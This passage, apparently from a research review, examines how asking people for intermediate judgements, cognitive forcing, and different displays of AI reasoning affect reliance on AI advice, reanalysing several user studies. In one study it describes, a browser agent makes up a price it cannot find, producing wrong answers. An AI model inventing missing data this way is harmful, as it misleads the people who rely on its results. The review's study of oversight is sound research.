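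## Does asking for intermediate decisions change behaviour?

To score a step, researchers usually have to ask participants about it. Someone who would have read the claim about the trade treaty and formed an overall impression must now say whether the GATS is a treaty, what it is for and who belongs to it. Those questions may change how the person reads the evidence and treats the AI's advice. Psychologists call this effect, in which measuring a behaviour changes it, reactivity. If the effect is strong, step scores describe only people who have had to answer step questions, which most AI users never do.

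### The same AI steps, with and without questions

Two conditions in the fact-checking experiment by He and colleagues come close to testing this. People in MST-GT and MSTworkflow saw the same AI sub-facts and answers beside the AI's final advice, but only those in MSTworkflow had first judged the sub-facts themselves. The table also includes MSTworkflow+, where people also labelled excerpts. The two rows on right and wrong advice come from the results for each claim.

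| | MST-GT | MSTworkflow | MSTworkflow+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| RSR | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Followed right advice (7 claims) | 86% | 80% | 74% |
| Rejected wrong advice (3 claims) | 24% | 34% | 32% |

People who had judged the sub-facts followed the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. This lowered their accuracy when the AI was right and raised it by nearly as much when the AI was wrong, so final accuracy was almost the same. But a researcher who used MSTworkflow to estimate how much people rely on an AI that shows its steps would have underestimated agreement by eight points.

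When the advice was wrong, the gain was 17.5 points for the moth claim, 12.9 for the Travelling Church and −0.5 for the Orient Express. With only three such claims, the 95% confidence interval for the average gain runs from about −13 to +33 points.

The two groups also differed in ways other than the questions. People in MSTworkflow saw the excerpts sorted by sub-fact and knew how the AI had split the claim before they saw its advice. The last screen also reminded them of their own answers, which alone might help someone keep a right answer. To isolate the effect of the questions, researchers would need a group that reads the same sub-facts in the same layout without answering anything.

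He and colleagues suggest that the workflow gave people a more critical mindset, based partly on a fall in their confidence after they saw the AI's advice. This is weak evidence because the confidence figure before the advice is an average over three sub-facts, while the figure after it is for the whole claim. Someone who is 90% sure of each of three independent sub-facts should be only 73% sure that all three are true, so some of the fall could occur without any change of mind.

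### The cost of more questions

Participants rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire with scales for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. People in MSTworkflow+ reported significantly higher mental demand than every other group and more frustration than the Control group. The other four scales showed no significant differences.

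He and colleagues report no such increase for MSTworkflow. Participants seem to have tolerated 30 questions about sub-facts but not 90 further labels. All participants received the same basic payment, so those with the longest task earned the least per hour, which may have added to their frustration.

With labelling, RSR fell back to about its level without step questions, and He and colleagues suspect overload was the cause. However, people in MSTworkflow+ rejected wrong advice almost as often as people in MSTworkflow (32% versus 34%), and they agreed with the AI less often overall. The clearer loss was on claims where the AI was right. The fall in RSR may partly reflect a change in which people's first answers were right.

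### Committing to an answer first

The labelling task was meant to work like a cognitive forcing function, which interrupts quick, habitual judgement and makes people think at the moment of decision. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice. In its three designs, people either answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they asked.

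The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they first had to choose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, which was an intermediate decision, and then replace it with a similar-tasting one that was lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. The table compares the three forcing designs with two designs that showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately.

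| When the AI was wrong | Shown straight away | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% |
| Copied the AI's whole answer | 30% | 26% |
| Got the whole answer right | 3% | 9% |

Over-reliance fell significantly on the first step but not on the whole answer. Someone who removed the ingredient the AI wrongly suggested removing, but chose a different replacement, had followed the AI's error, yet this counts as the person's own mistake in the whole-answer score.

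The result is only indirect evidence that early commitment protects people from bad advice, though it is often taken to show that. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, so waiting may work as well as answering first. Forcing also didn't remove the harm from bad advice, since people without any AI chose the right ingredient for the same meals 49% of the time. Forcing made no significant difference to accuracy over all meals, including those where the AI was right.

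Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment on psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, in which three forcing methods did not reduce bias from AI recommendations. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, holding back the advice showed some potential to reduce over-reliance but made under-reliance more likely, and overall performance stayed the same. The fact-checking workflow produced a similar trade-off between over-reliance and under-reliance.

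### One step or two

If committing to an answer early changes reliance, the two-stage procedure, in which people answer before seeing the AI's output, has the same problem. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared this procedure with showing the output immediately, in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, found the opposite. They recruited 300 people to play staff in a university support office and analysed the results of 298. Each person saw the records of 15 students and predicted whether each student would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on four of the 15. Half of the participants saw the AI's prediction immediately (one step), and the others made their own prediction before seeing it (two steps). Some participants in each half also saw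 an explanation that named the three most relevant features.

People in the two-step groups accepted wrong advice significantly more often (p = .001). The coefficient of 0.46 in the statistical model implies that their odds of accepting it were about 1.6 times as high. At those odds, someone who would otherwise accept wrong advice 40% of the time would accept it about 51% of the time. Overall agreement was also higher, but the evidence for that was weaker (p = .06).

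The result surprised Spillner and colleagues, who would have expected half-hearted participants to stick to their first choice. They suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's view. But the p-value may be too low. The statistical model accounted for some students being harder to judge than others, though apparently not for the effect of answering first varying between students, and the AI's advice was wrong for only four students.

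The study also shows how loosely stated trust and behaviour are connected. Trust on a questionnaire correlated only weakly with agreement and with switching (0.25 in both cases), so it accounts for about 6% of the variation in either. Agreement and switching correlated at 0.70. The procedure affected the two kinds of trust differently as well:

- **Behaviour:** answering first increased over-reliance, whether or not people saw explanations.
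- **Stated trust:** answering first had no effect of its own. With explanations, average trust was 3.34 out of 5 in the two-step group and 3.09 in the one-step group. Without them, it was 3.20 and 3.25.

A researcher who tested explanations in only one procedure could therefore have reached the wrong conclusion about the other. Answering first lowered reliance among the radiologists but raised it here, so researchers can't correct for the two-stage procedure by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

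### Changing only the question

A more direct test is to keep everything on screen the same and vary whether people have to answer. Humr and Canan (2024) did this in *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*, where 192 people looked at 21 pictures labelled by an AI. One group had to agree or disagree with each label, and the other only had to acknowledge it. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to leave that decision to the AI in future.

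If asking merely records a judgement that people make anyway, both groups should be equally willing to delegate. The law of total probability gives the expected share:

P(delegate) = P(agree) × P(delegate if agree) + P(disagree) × P(delegate if disagree)

Suppose one group has to say whether they agree with the AI's label, while another group only acknowledges it. In the first group, 70% agree, and 60% of those delegate. Of the 30% who disagree, 20% delegate. The group's overall delegation rate is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 48%. If only 40% of the second group delegate, asking the question has raised delegation by eight percentage points.

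Humr and Canan found that people who had to agree or disagree with the AI were more willing to delegate to it than people who weren't asked. They model this with quantum probability, a mathematical framework in which a measurement can change the state it measures. The groups were randomly assigned, so the difference between them is enough to show that the question had an effect, whether or not the model is right. But participants only rated their willingness to delegate in future, which isn't the same as relying on the AI. They also didn't know that the AI's labels were right only 48% of the time, so greater willingness to delegate was hardly an improvement.

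In this experiment people judged the AI's answer, whereas in the fact-checking workflow they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. People may become committed to an answer once they have endorsed it, whether it is the AI's or their own. That would explain why judging the AI's answer increased willingness to rely on the AI and answering first reduced agreement with it, but it doesn't explain the result of Spillner and colleagues.

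Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning trust in AI research*, varied the timing and length of a trust questionnaire given to 149 people. They found no effect on agreement with the AI, though a study of this size could have missed a small one. A questionnaire about general attitudes may be less disruptive than a step question because it doesn't require people to take a position on the case at hand.

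### How often an agent should ask

Step questions can be built into AI agents. Many agents ask the user to confirm only the finished result, when an early mistake may already have spoiled everything after it. Checking every action prevents this but takes time. In a preliminary study with eight people, one participant said "I'd rather do it myself" about checking every step.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model that chooses when to ask. For each possible next checkpoint, it adds up:

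1. the time the user needs to confirm the result so far
2. the chance that every step since the last check is right × the expected time for the rest of the task
3. for each step where the first error might be, the chance that it is there × the time to find it, correct it, redo the work and finish the task

The model then selects the checkpoints with the lowest expected total time. In one example, an agent has five steps with success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and each confirmation, inspection and repeated action takes one unit of time. Once the first step is known to be right, the model places checks after the second and third steps, then none until the end.

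The researchers tested this with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Everyone used both the model's checkpoints and a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut the average time per task from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them. The benefit depended on where the error was:

| Position of the error | Change in total time with checkpoints |
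|---|---|
| Early | about −29% |
| Middle | about −2% |
| Late | +4.5% |

These results concern time and preference, not reliance. The model rests on two assumptions: users recognise an error when they inspect it, and everything before an approved checkpoint is correct. In the preliminary study, participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. If someone approves a faulty step at a checkpoint, later searches will start after that step, so the error becomes harder to find. Researchers could measure this risk by recording how often people approve checkpoints that contain an error.

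### Reducing the effect of the questions

When a product will ask users the same questions as the experiment, the results should include the effect of asking. Spillner and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating a system with the procedure its users will follow. Reactivity is a problem when researchers add questions that real users won't see, and each way of dealing with it has a drawback.

A control group that sees the same material without step questions shows how much the questions change final answers, but not how people in that group judged the steps. If agreement scores vary as much as they did in the fact-checking experiment, researchers would need about 42 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.08, and about 166 per group for a difference of 0.04. These figures account only for differences between people, so researchers would also need many claims.

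Asking about a random subset of steps reduces the burden on participants. If each person judged one sub-fact per claim, they would answer 10 step questions instead of 30, and a large group would still cover every sub-fact. But researchers wouldn't have a complete record of anyone's steps for any claim, so they couldn't tell whether a right verdict rested on a wrong step. Individual scores would also be less reliable. For someone with an accuracy of 0.73, the standard deviation due to chance would rise from 0.08 to 0.14. People who know they may be asked about any sub-fact could also prepare for all three.

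Asking about intermediate decisions after the final answer can't affect that answer, but by then people have seen the AI's steps, so researchers can't collect the independent first judgement that step-level RAIR and RSR require. People may also adjust their account to fit their verdict. After the first claim, participants will expect the questions and may start working through the steps on the next one. Saving all the questions for the end of the session avoids this, but people will have forgotten much of what they thought.

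Researchers can log what people open or read without asking them anything, but these logs record attention rather than judgement. Logging clicks can also change behaviour, since someone who has to open nine excerpts one by one may read fewer than someone who sees all nine on the page.

Researchers can combine two of these methods by giving one group no step questions and another group questions on a random half of its claims. Comparing the groups shows the total effect of asking. Comparing claims with and without questions in the second group shows how much of the effect is limited to the claims people were asked about and how much carries over to the rest of their work.

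## When transparency helps, by level of measurement

In the fact-checking experiment, the final answers give little evidence that showing an AI's steps helps people catch its mistakes, as designers often hope. The Control group, which saw only the AI's verdict, had the highest accuracy overall and on claims where people's first answer differed from the AI's. On those claims, 64% of the Control group's final answers were right, compared with 52% in both MST-GT and MSTworkflow and 49% in MSTworkflow+.

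He and colleagues nevertheless suggest using the multi-step workflow when the AI's confidence is low, because they think it helps against misleading advice. The results for the three misleading claims give this little support, but the results for all ten claims suggest that the workflow may have had a different effect.

### Ten claims, one at a time

The table shows the share of people who gave the right final verdict on each claim.

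| Claim | Truth | AI's verdict | Control | MST-GT | MSTworkflow | MSTworkflow minus Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orient Express | True | **False** | 33.3% | 15.0% | 14.5% | −18.8 |
| *Teldenia strigosa*, a moth | False | **True** | 9.3% | 8.3% | 25.8% | +16.5 |
| Travelling Church | False | **True** | 59.3% | 50.0% | 62.9% | +3.6 |
| Adrian Haynes | True | True | 79.6% | 63.3% | 50.0% | −29.6 |
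| Lewis Friedman's shows | True | True | 70.4% | 68.3% | 59.7% | −10.7 |
| Trade treaty | True | True | 94.4% | 100% | 98.4% | +4.0 |
| Edgar McInnis | True | True | 98.1% | 100% | 91.9% | −6.2 |
| Tosi Fasinro | False | False | 85.2% | 86.7% | 83.9% | −1.3 |
| Stephanie Flanders | False | False | 87.0% | 90.0% | 83.9% | −3.1 |
| Wild water buffalo | False | False | 90.7% | 91.7% | 90.3% | −0.4 |

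On average, the workflow made almost no difference on the three claims with wrong advice (34.4% vs. 34.0% in Control), and it seems to have done harm on the seven with correct advice (79.7% vs. 86.5% in Control).

Its success with the moth claim is no more convincing than its failure with the Orient Express claim. If we test each claim separately, both differences have a p-value of about 0.02. (The percentages imply that MSTworkflow had 62 members and MST-GT had 60. The text gives these numbers the other way round, probably by mistake.)

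The claims that the workflow helped with have something else in common, which is that both were false. Sorting all ten claims by their truth as well as by the AI's advice gives these average differences between MSTworkflow and Control, in percentage points:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **True claims** | −11 (4 claims) | −19 (1 claim) |
| **False claims** | −2 (3 claims) | +10 (2 claims) |

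People in the workflow seem to have become more inclined to answer "false", as we would expect if they rejected a claim whenever they doubted one of its parts. Doing so would help them when the AI wrongly called a claim true and hurt them when it wrongly called a claim false. This explanation doesn't fit the results perfectly, since they did no better than Control on false claims that the AI also called false, but accuracy on those was already high.

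Only one claim in the "AI wrong" column was true, so the experiment can't separate this explanation from others. The Orient Express claim was also the only one on which the AI had misjudged two sub-facts. The public data from He and colleagues should show whether people who rejected true claims had usually doubted just one sub-fact.

Control's overall advantage of 4.6 points is somewhat more robust. Control stays ahead when any single claim is left out, by between 1.8 and 6.9 points. But the size of the advantage depends heavily on the claim about Adrian Haynes, one of the two claims with an unsettled sub-fact. That claim accounts for more than half of what the workflow group lost on the seven claims where the advice was right.

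### Did showing the steps raise agreement?

He et al. call the 0.03 rise in agreement from Control to MST-GT significant, but their table of pairwise tests doesn't list it. The same sentence and table appear in He's dissertation, published in October 2025.

The published averages favour the table, but an ordinary t-test using those averages and their standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.19, so a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

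People who saw the steps agreed with the AI more often overall than Control did, but all of the increase came from the three claims where the AI's advice was wrong. On those claims, they agreed 75.6% of the time, against 66.0% for Control. On the seven claims with right advice, they agreed slightly less often than Control (85.7% against 86.5%).

This fits the much lower RSR in MST-GT. The difference goes in the same direction on all three misleading claims, though it is only one point for the moth claim. It is better evidence of over-reliance than the agreement fraction. But with only three claims, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference runs from about −12 to +31 points.

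### Written reasoning and highlights

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used more varied material in *AI Knows Best?*, an experiment on tutoring. They asked 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, for example because it recognised effort rather than talent. Everyone used five displays, with 20 pieces of praise for each. The AI, an old version of GPT-4, was right on 16 of the 20.

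The table gives averages for all participants, calculated from the separate results for tutors and non-tutors.

| Display | Accuracy | Errors when the AI was wrong | Errors when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 70.5% | 52.6% | 23.7% |
| AI's label only | 72.3% | 70.8% | 17.0% |
| Label and highlights | 73.5% | 72.4% | 15.0% |
| Label and written reasoning | 73.7% | 77.4% | 13.5% |
| Label, highlights and reasoning | 74.9% | 77.9% | 12.1% |

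Chen and colleagues call the errors in the third column over-reliance and those in the last column under-reliance. Written reasoning raised over-reliance by about six points and reduced under-reliance by about three (p = .004 for both). It had no significant effect on accuracy.

These results are compatible because the AI gave right advice four times as often as wrong advice. Per 20 tasks, the written reasoning added about half a right answer on tasks where the AI was right and removed about a quarter of one on tasks where it was wrong. If the two effects stayed the same size, written reasoning would lower accuracy once the AI was right less than about 65% of the time. A study with a less accurate AI could therefore find that the same display lowers accuracy.

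In the row without AI, people made mistakes on more than half of the cases the AI got wrong, so the over-reliance figures partly reflect how hard these cases were. Seeing the AI's label raised that error rate by about 18 percentage points, and seeing its reasoning as well raised it by about six more. In three of every four cases the AI got wrong, it had called good praise ineffective, so "over-reliance" here mostly means being too critical of a tutor.

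Highlighting had no significant effect on either kind of error. Under-reliance was still nearly two points lower with highlighting, about half the reduction seen with written reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that the two displays differ in this respect. Both displays also slowed people down, from about six seconds per task with the label alone to between 10 and 13 seconds with any explanation.

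### Traces, summaries and two-sided arguments

Many current models produce a long reasoning trace before they answer, and companies often show users a summary of it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several such displays in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited people who had finished high school and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem.

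Each of the five groups had 25 people. Each person saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. One group saw only the answer. The other four also saw, respectively, the full trace, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, and arguments for and against it. Other models wrote the summaries and arguments.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | False trust | Explanations rated helpful |
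|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% | – |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% | 64.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| One-sided argument | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| Two-sided argument | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% | 72.4% |

False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Palod and colleagues state that traces and one-sided arguments increased it, but in their results it was highest for people who saw only the answer. They attribute this to the participants' limited knowledge. Limited knowledge can't explain the difference, because they assigned people to groups at random, so the other groups should have known equally little.

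The trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged, so it helped people tell them apart. They also describe traces as persuasive but not informative, which doesn't fit this result, because a purely persuasive display would make people accept more right and wrong answers alike. The one-sided argument fits their description a little better because it raised both rates, though it raised acceptance of right answers more.

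The two-sided argument and the summary both led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, though the summary's effects were smaller. Palod and colleagues favour the two-sided argument, which they describe as the only display that did both. The samples are too small to establish much. Each group judged only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers, so the margin of error for a difference between two groups is at least 13 points. The trace's effect on right answers is barely larger than that, and the two-sided argument's effect on wrong answers, at seven points, is well below it.

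If we take the figures at face value, people reached 60.4% accuracy with both the trace and the two-sided argument, but in different ways, much like the two kinds of explanation in the example by Schoeffer and colleagues. People with the trace accepted about seven more of every 100 right answers than people with the two-sided argument, and also about seven more of every 100 wrong ones. These effects on accuracy cancel out when half of the AI's answers are wrong.

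They would not cancel out with a better AI. Suppose it is right 90% of the time and people behave as they did here. Out of 1,000 answers, people would accept 66 more right ones and 7 more wrong ones with the trace than with the two-sided argument. The trace would be better unless accepting a wrong answer were more than nine times as harmful as rejecting a right one. In practice, people would probably also come to trust an AI more if it were usually right.

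A designer who relied on participants' opinions would have chosen the one-sided argument, which they rated helpful most often, although people who saw it accepted the most wrong answers. The trace had the lowest rating, and people's judgments differed most depending on whether they found it helpful. When people called a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. A confusing trace may have served as a useful warning, but people rated the trace after judging the answer, so they may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

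The best display may also depend on what people know. When they said they knew the answer to a problem, they were right more often with the answer alone (80.0%) than with the trace (63.6%). When they said they couldn't solve it, they were right more often with the trace (58.9%) than with the answer alone (46.7%). These subgroups are even smaller.

### Bad reasoning for a right verdict

Scoring the steps and scoring the final answer can lead to opposite judgements of the same person. In the moral scenarios used by Park and colleagues, half of the AI's verdicts matched the benchmark's label, whether or not the reasoning contained a planted error. Suppose someone notices an invented detail in the reasoning and therefore rejects a verdict that happens to be right. This person has done well by the researchers' standard, which is that people should detect and discount flawed reasoning, but a final-answer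 score would count the decision as under-reliance.

Because Park and colleagues average over right and wrong verdicts in their main analysis, the fall in agreement after a contradiction or an invented detail shows that people responded to the reasoning, but not that they made better decisions. Every participant also saw some reasoning, so the study can't show whether people would have been better off without it.

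One of the study's measures combines the two levels. It is the share of people who missed a planted error and relied heavily on the AI, defined as a rating of at least 5 out of 7 for agreement or trust.

| Planted error | Missed it | Missed it and relied heavily | Share of those who missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 60.6% | 27.5% | 45% |
| Contradiction | 31.0% | 14.5% | 47% |
| Invented detail | 33.7% | 13.0% | 39% |

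Missing steps look about twice as dangerous as the other errors. The last column suggests this is because people overlook them more often, since those who overlooked an error relied on the AI to a similar degree whatever its type. Designers should therefore focus on making missing steps visible, especially since these were also the most common error in reasoning from the six models that Park and colleagues examined.

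People reported an error in 50.4% of cases when the reasoning sounded hesitant and 40.5% when it sounded confident. These percentages appear to include cases where the reasoning had no errors, because they are well below the average detection rate for flawed reasoning. Some of the drop with confident reasoning could therefore be due to fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement.

### Following an agent's work

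AI agents pose a harder problem because their traces can include dozens of actions and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants.

The researchers first observed how people used the existing trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had made up an estimate for a youth price it couldn't find. Three participants noticed this but still got the answer wrong. These six attempts would therefore score three out of six for noticing the faulty step but zero for the final answer.

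The researchers then tried three ways of summarising a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's actions in order. A version with citations explained the answer and linked it to screenshots. The third, called a specification, listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, for example that the family would bring no guests. Participants could also open the full trace.

| Display | Accuracy, agent wrong | Accuracy, agent right | Average time |
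|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People who wrongly accepted an answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The flowchart made that process most prominent, and people who saw it were the least accurate when the agent was wrong. This suggests that an overview of sensible steps can hide a mistake in carrying them out, much as well-organised plans misled people in the plan-then-execute study.

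The ranking of the three displays is much less certain. Each display had its own three tasks, two with a wrong answer and one with a right answer, so the specification may have had easier tasks. The specification's perfect score for right answers comes from a single question. The explanations people gave for their mistakes are more informative here than the percentages.

For their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around requirements and assumptions. They report its effects as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, adjusted for small samples:

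- **Time to find errors:** −0.65
- **Accuracy:** +0.18
- **Confidence that the agent was right, when people missed an error:** +0.85

The display would look successful to a researcher who measured only time, but dangerous to one who measured only confidence after missed errors. Its effect on accuracy is better described as unknown than as zero, because a study of 12 people can't rule out a moderate improvement.

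The confidence result may also suffer from post-treatment bias, because it covers only the errors people missed. If the display helped people catch the mistakes they were already unsure about, average confidence on the remaining misses would be higher even if the display had made nobody more confident. Comparing people's confidence on all wrong answers, caught or missed, would avoid this problem.

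### Persuasion and discrimination

A common worry is that explanations make people follow an AI more, whether it is right or wrong. As a test of this, the next table shows by how many percentage points each display changed the share of advice people followed, in the experiments with a comparison group that saw only the AI's answer.

| Display | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI's steps (MST-GT) | −1 | +10 |
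| Judging the steps first (MSTworkflow) | −7 | 0 |
| Written reasoning, tutoring | +3 | +6 |
| Highlights, tutoring | +2 | +1 |
| Reasoning trace | +15 | 0 |
| Reasoning summary | +6 | −3 |
| One-sided argument | +14 | +4 |
| Two-sided argument | +7 | −7 |

Only written reasoning and the one-sided argument clearly follow the expected pattern, and the one-sided argument's increase in agreement with wrong advice could be due to chance. The worry is reasonable, but it does not hold for displayed reasoning in general. Much of this variation is not visible in overall agreement, which rose by two points with MST-GT and did not change with the two-sided argument, although the two had opposite effects on agreement with wrong advice.

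A more consistent finding is that people's impressions are a poor guide to which display helps them. It appears in the helpfulness ratings for one-sided arguments and in the confidence of people who missed an agent's errors. *To rely or not to rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025), a larger experiment, adds some support. It tested three ways of modifying a language model's advice with 400 people, who worked on logic problems and numerical estimates. The changes reduced over-reliance but generally didn't improve appropriate reliance, and in some contexts people became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting advice.

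The clearest benefit at two levels comes from the display-format experiment with mathematics solutions, where the graph helped students recognise wrong solutions and name the faulty step. Those students could check each step themselves, but people in the experiment by Palod and colleagues usually could not. A trace may therefore have helped them only because reasoning that leads to a right answer tends to read better. Researchers could ask everyone who rejects an answer to name the step that made them doubt it. This would show whether they had found the error or merely disliked the explanation.
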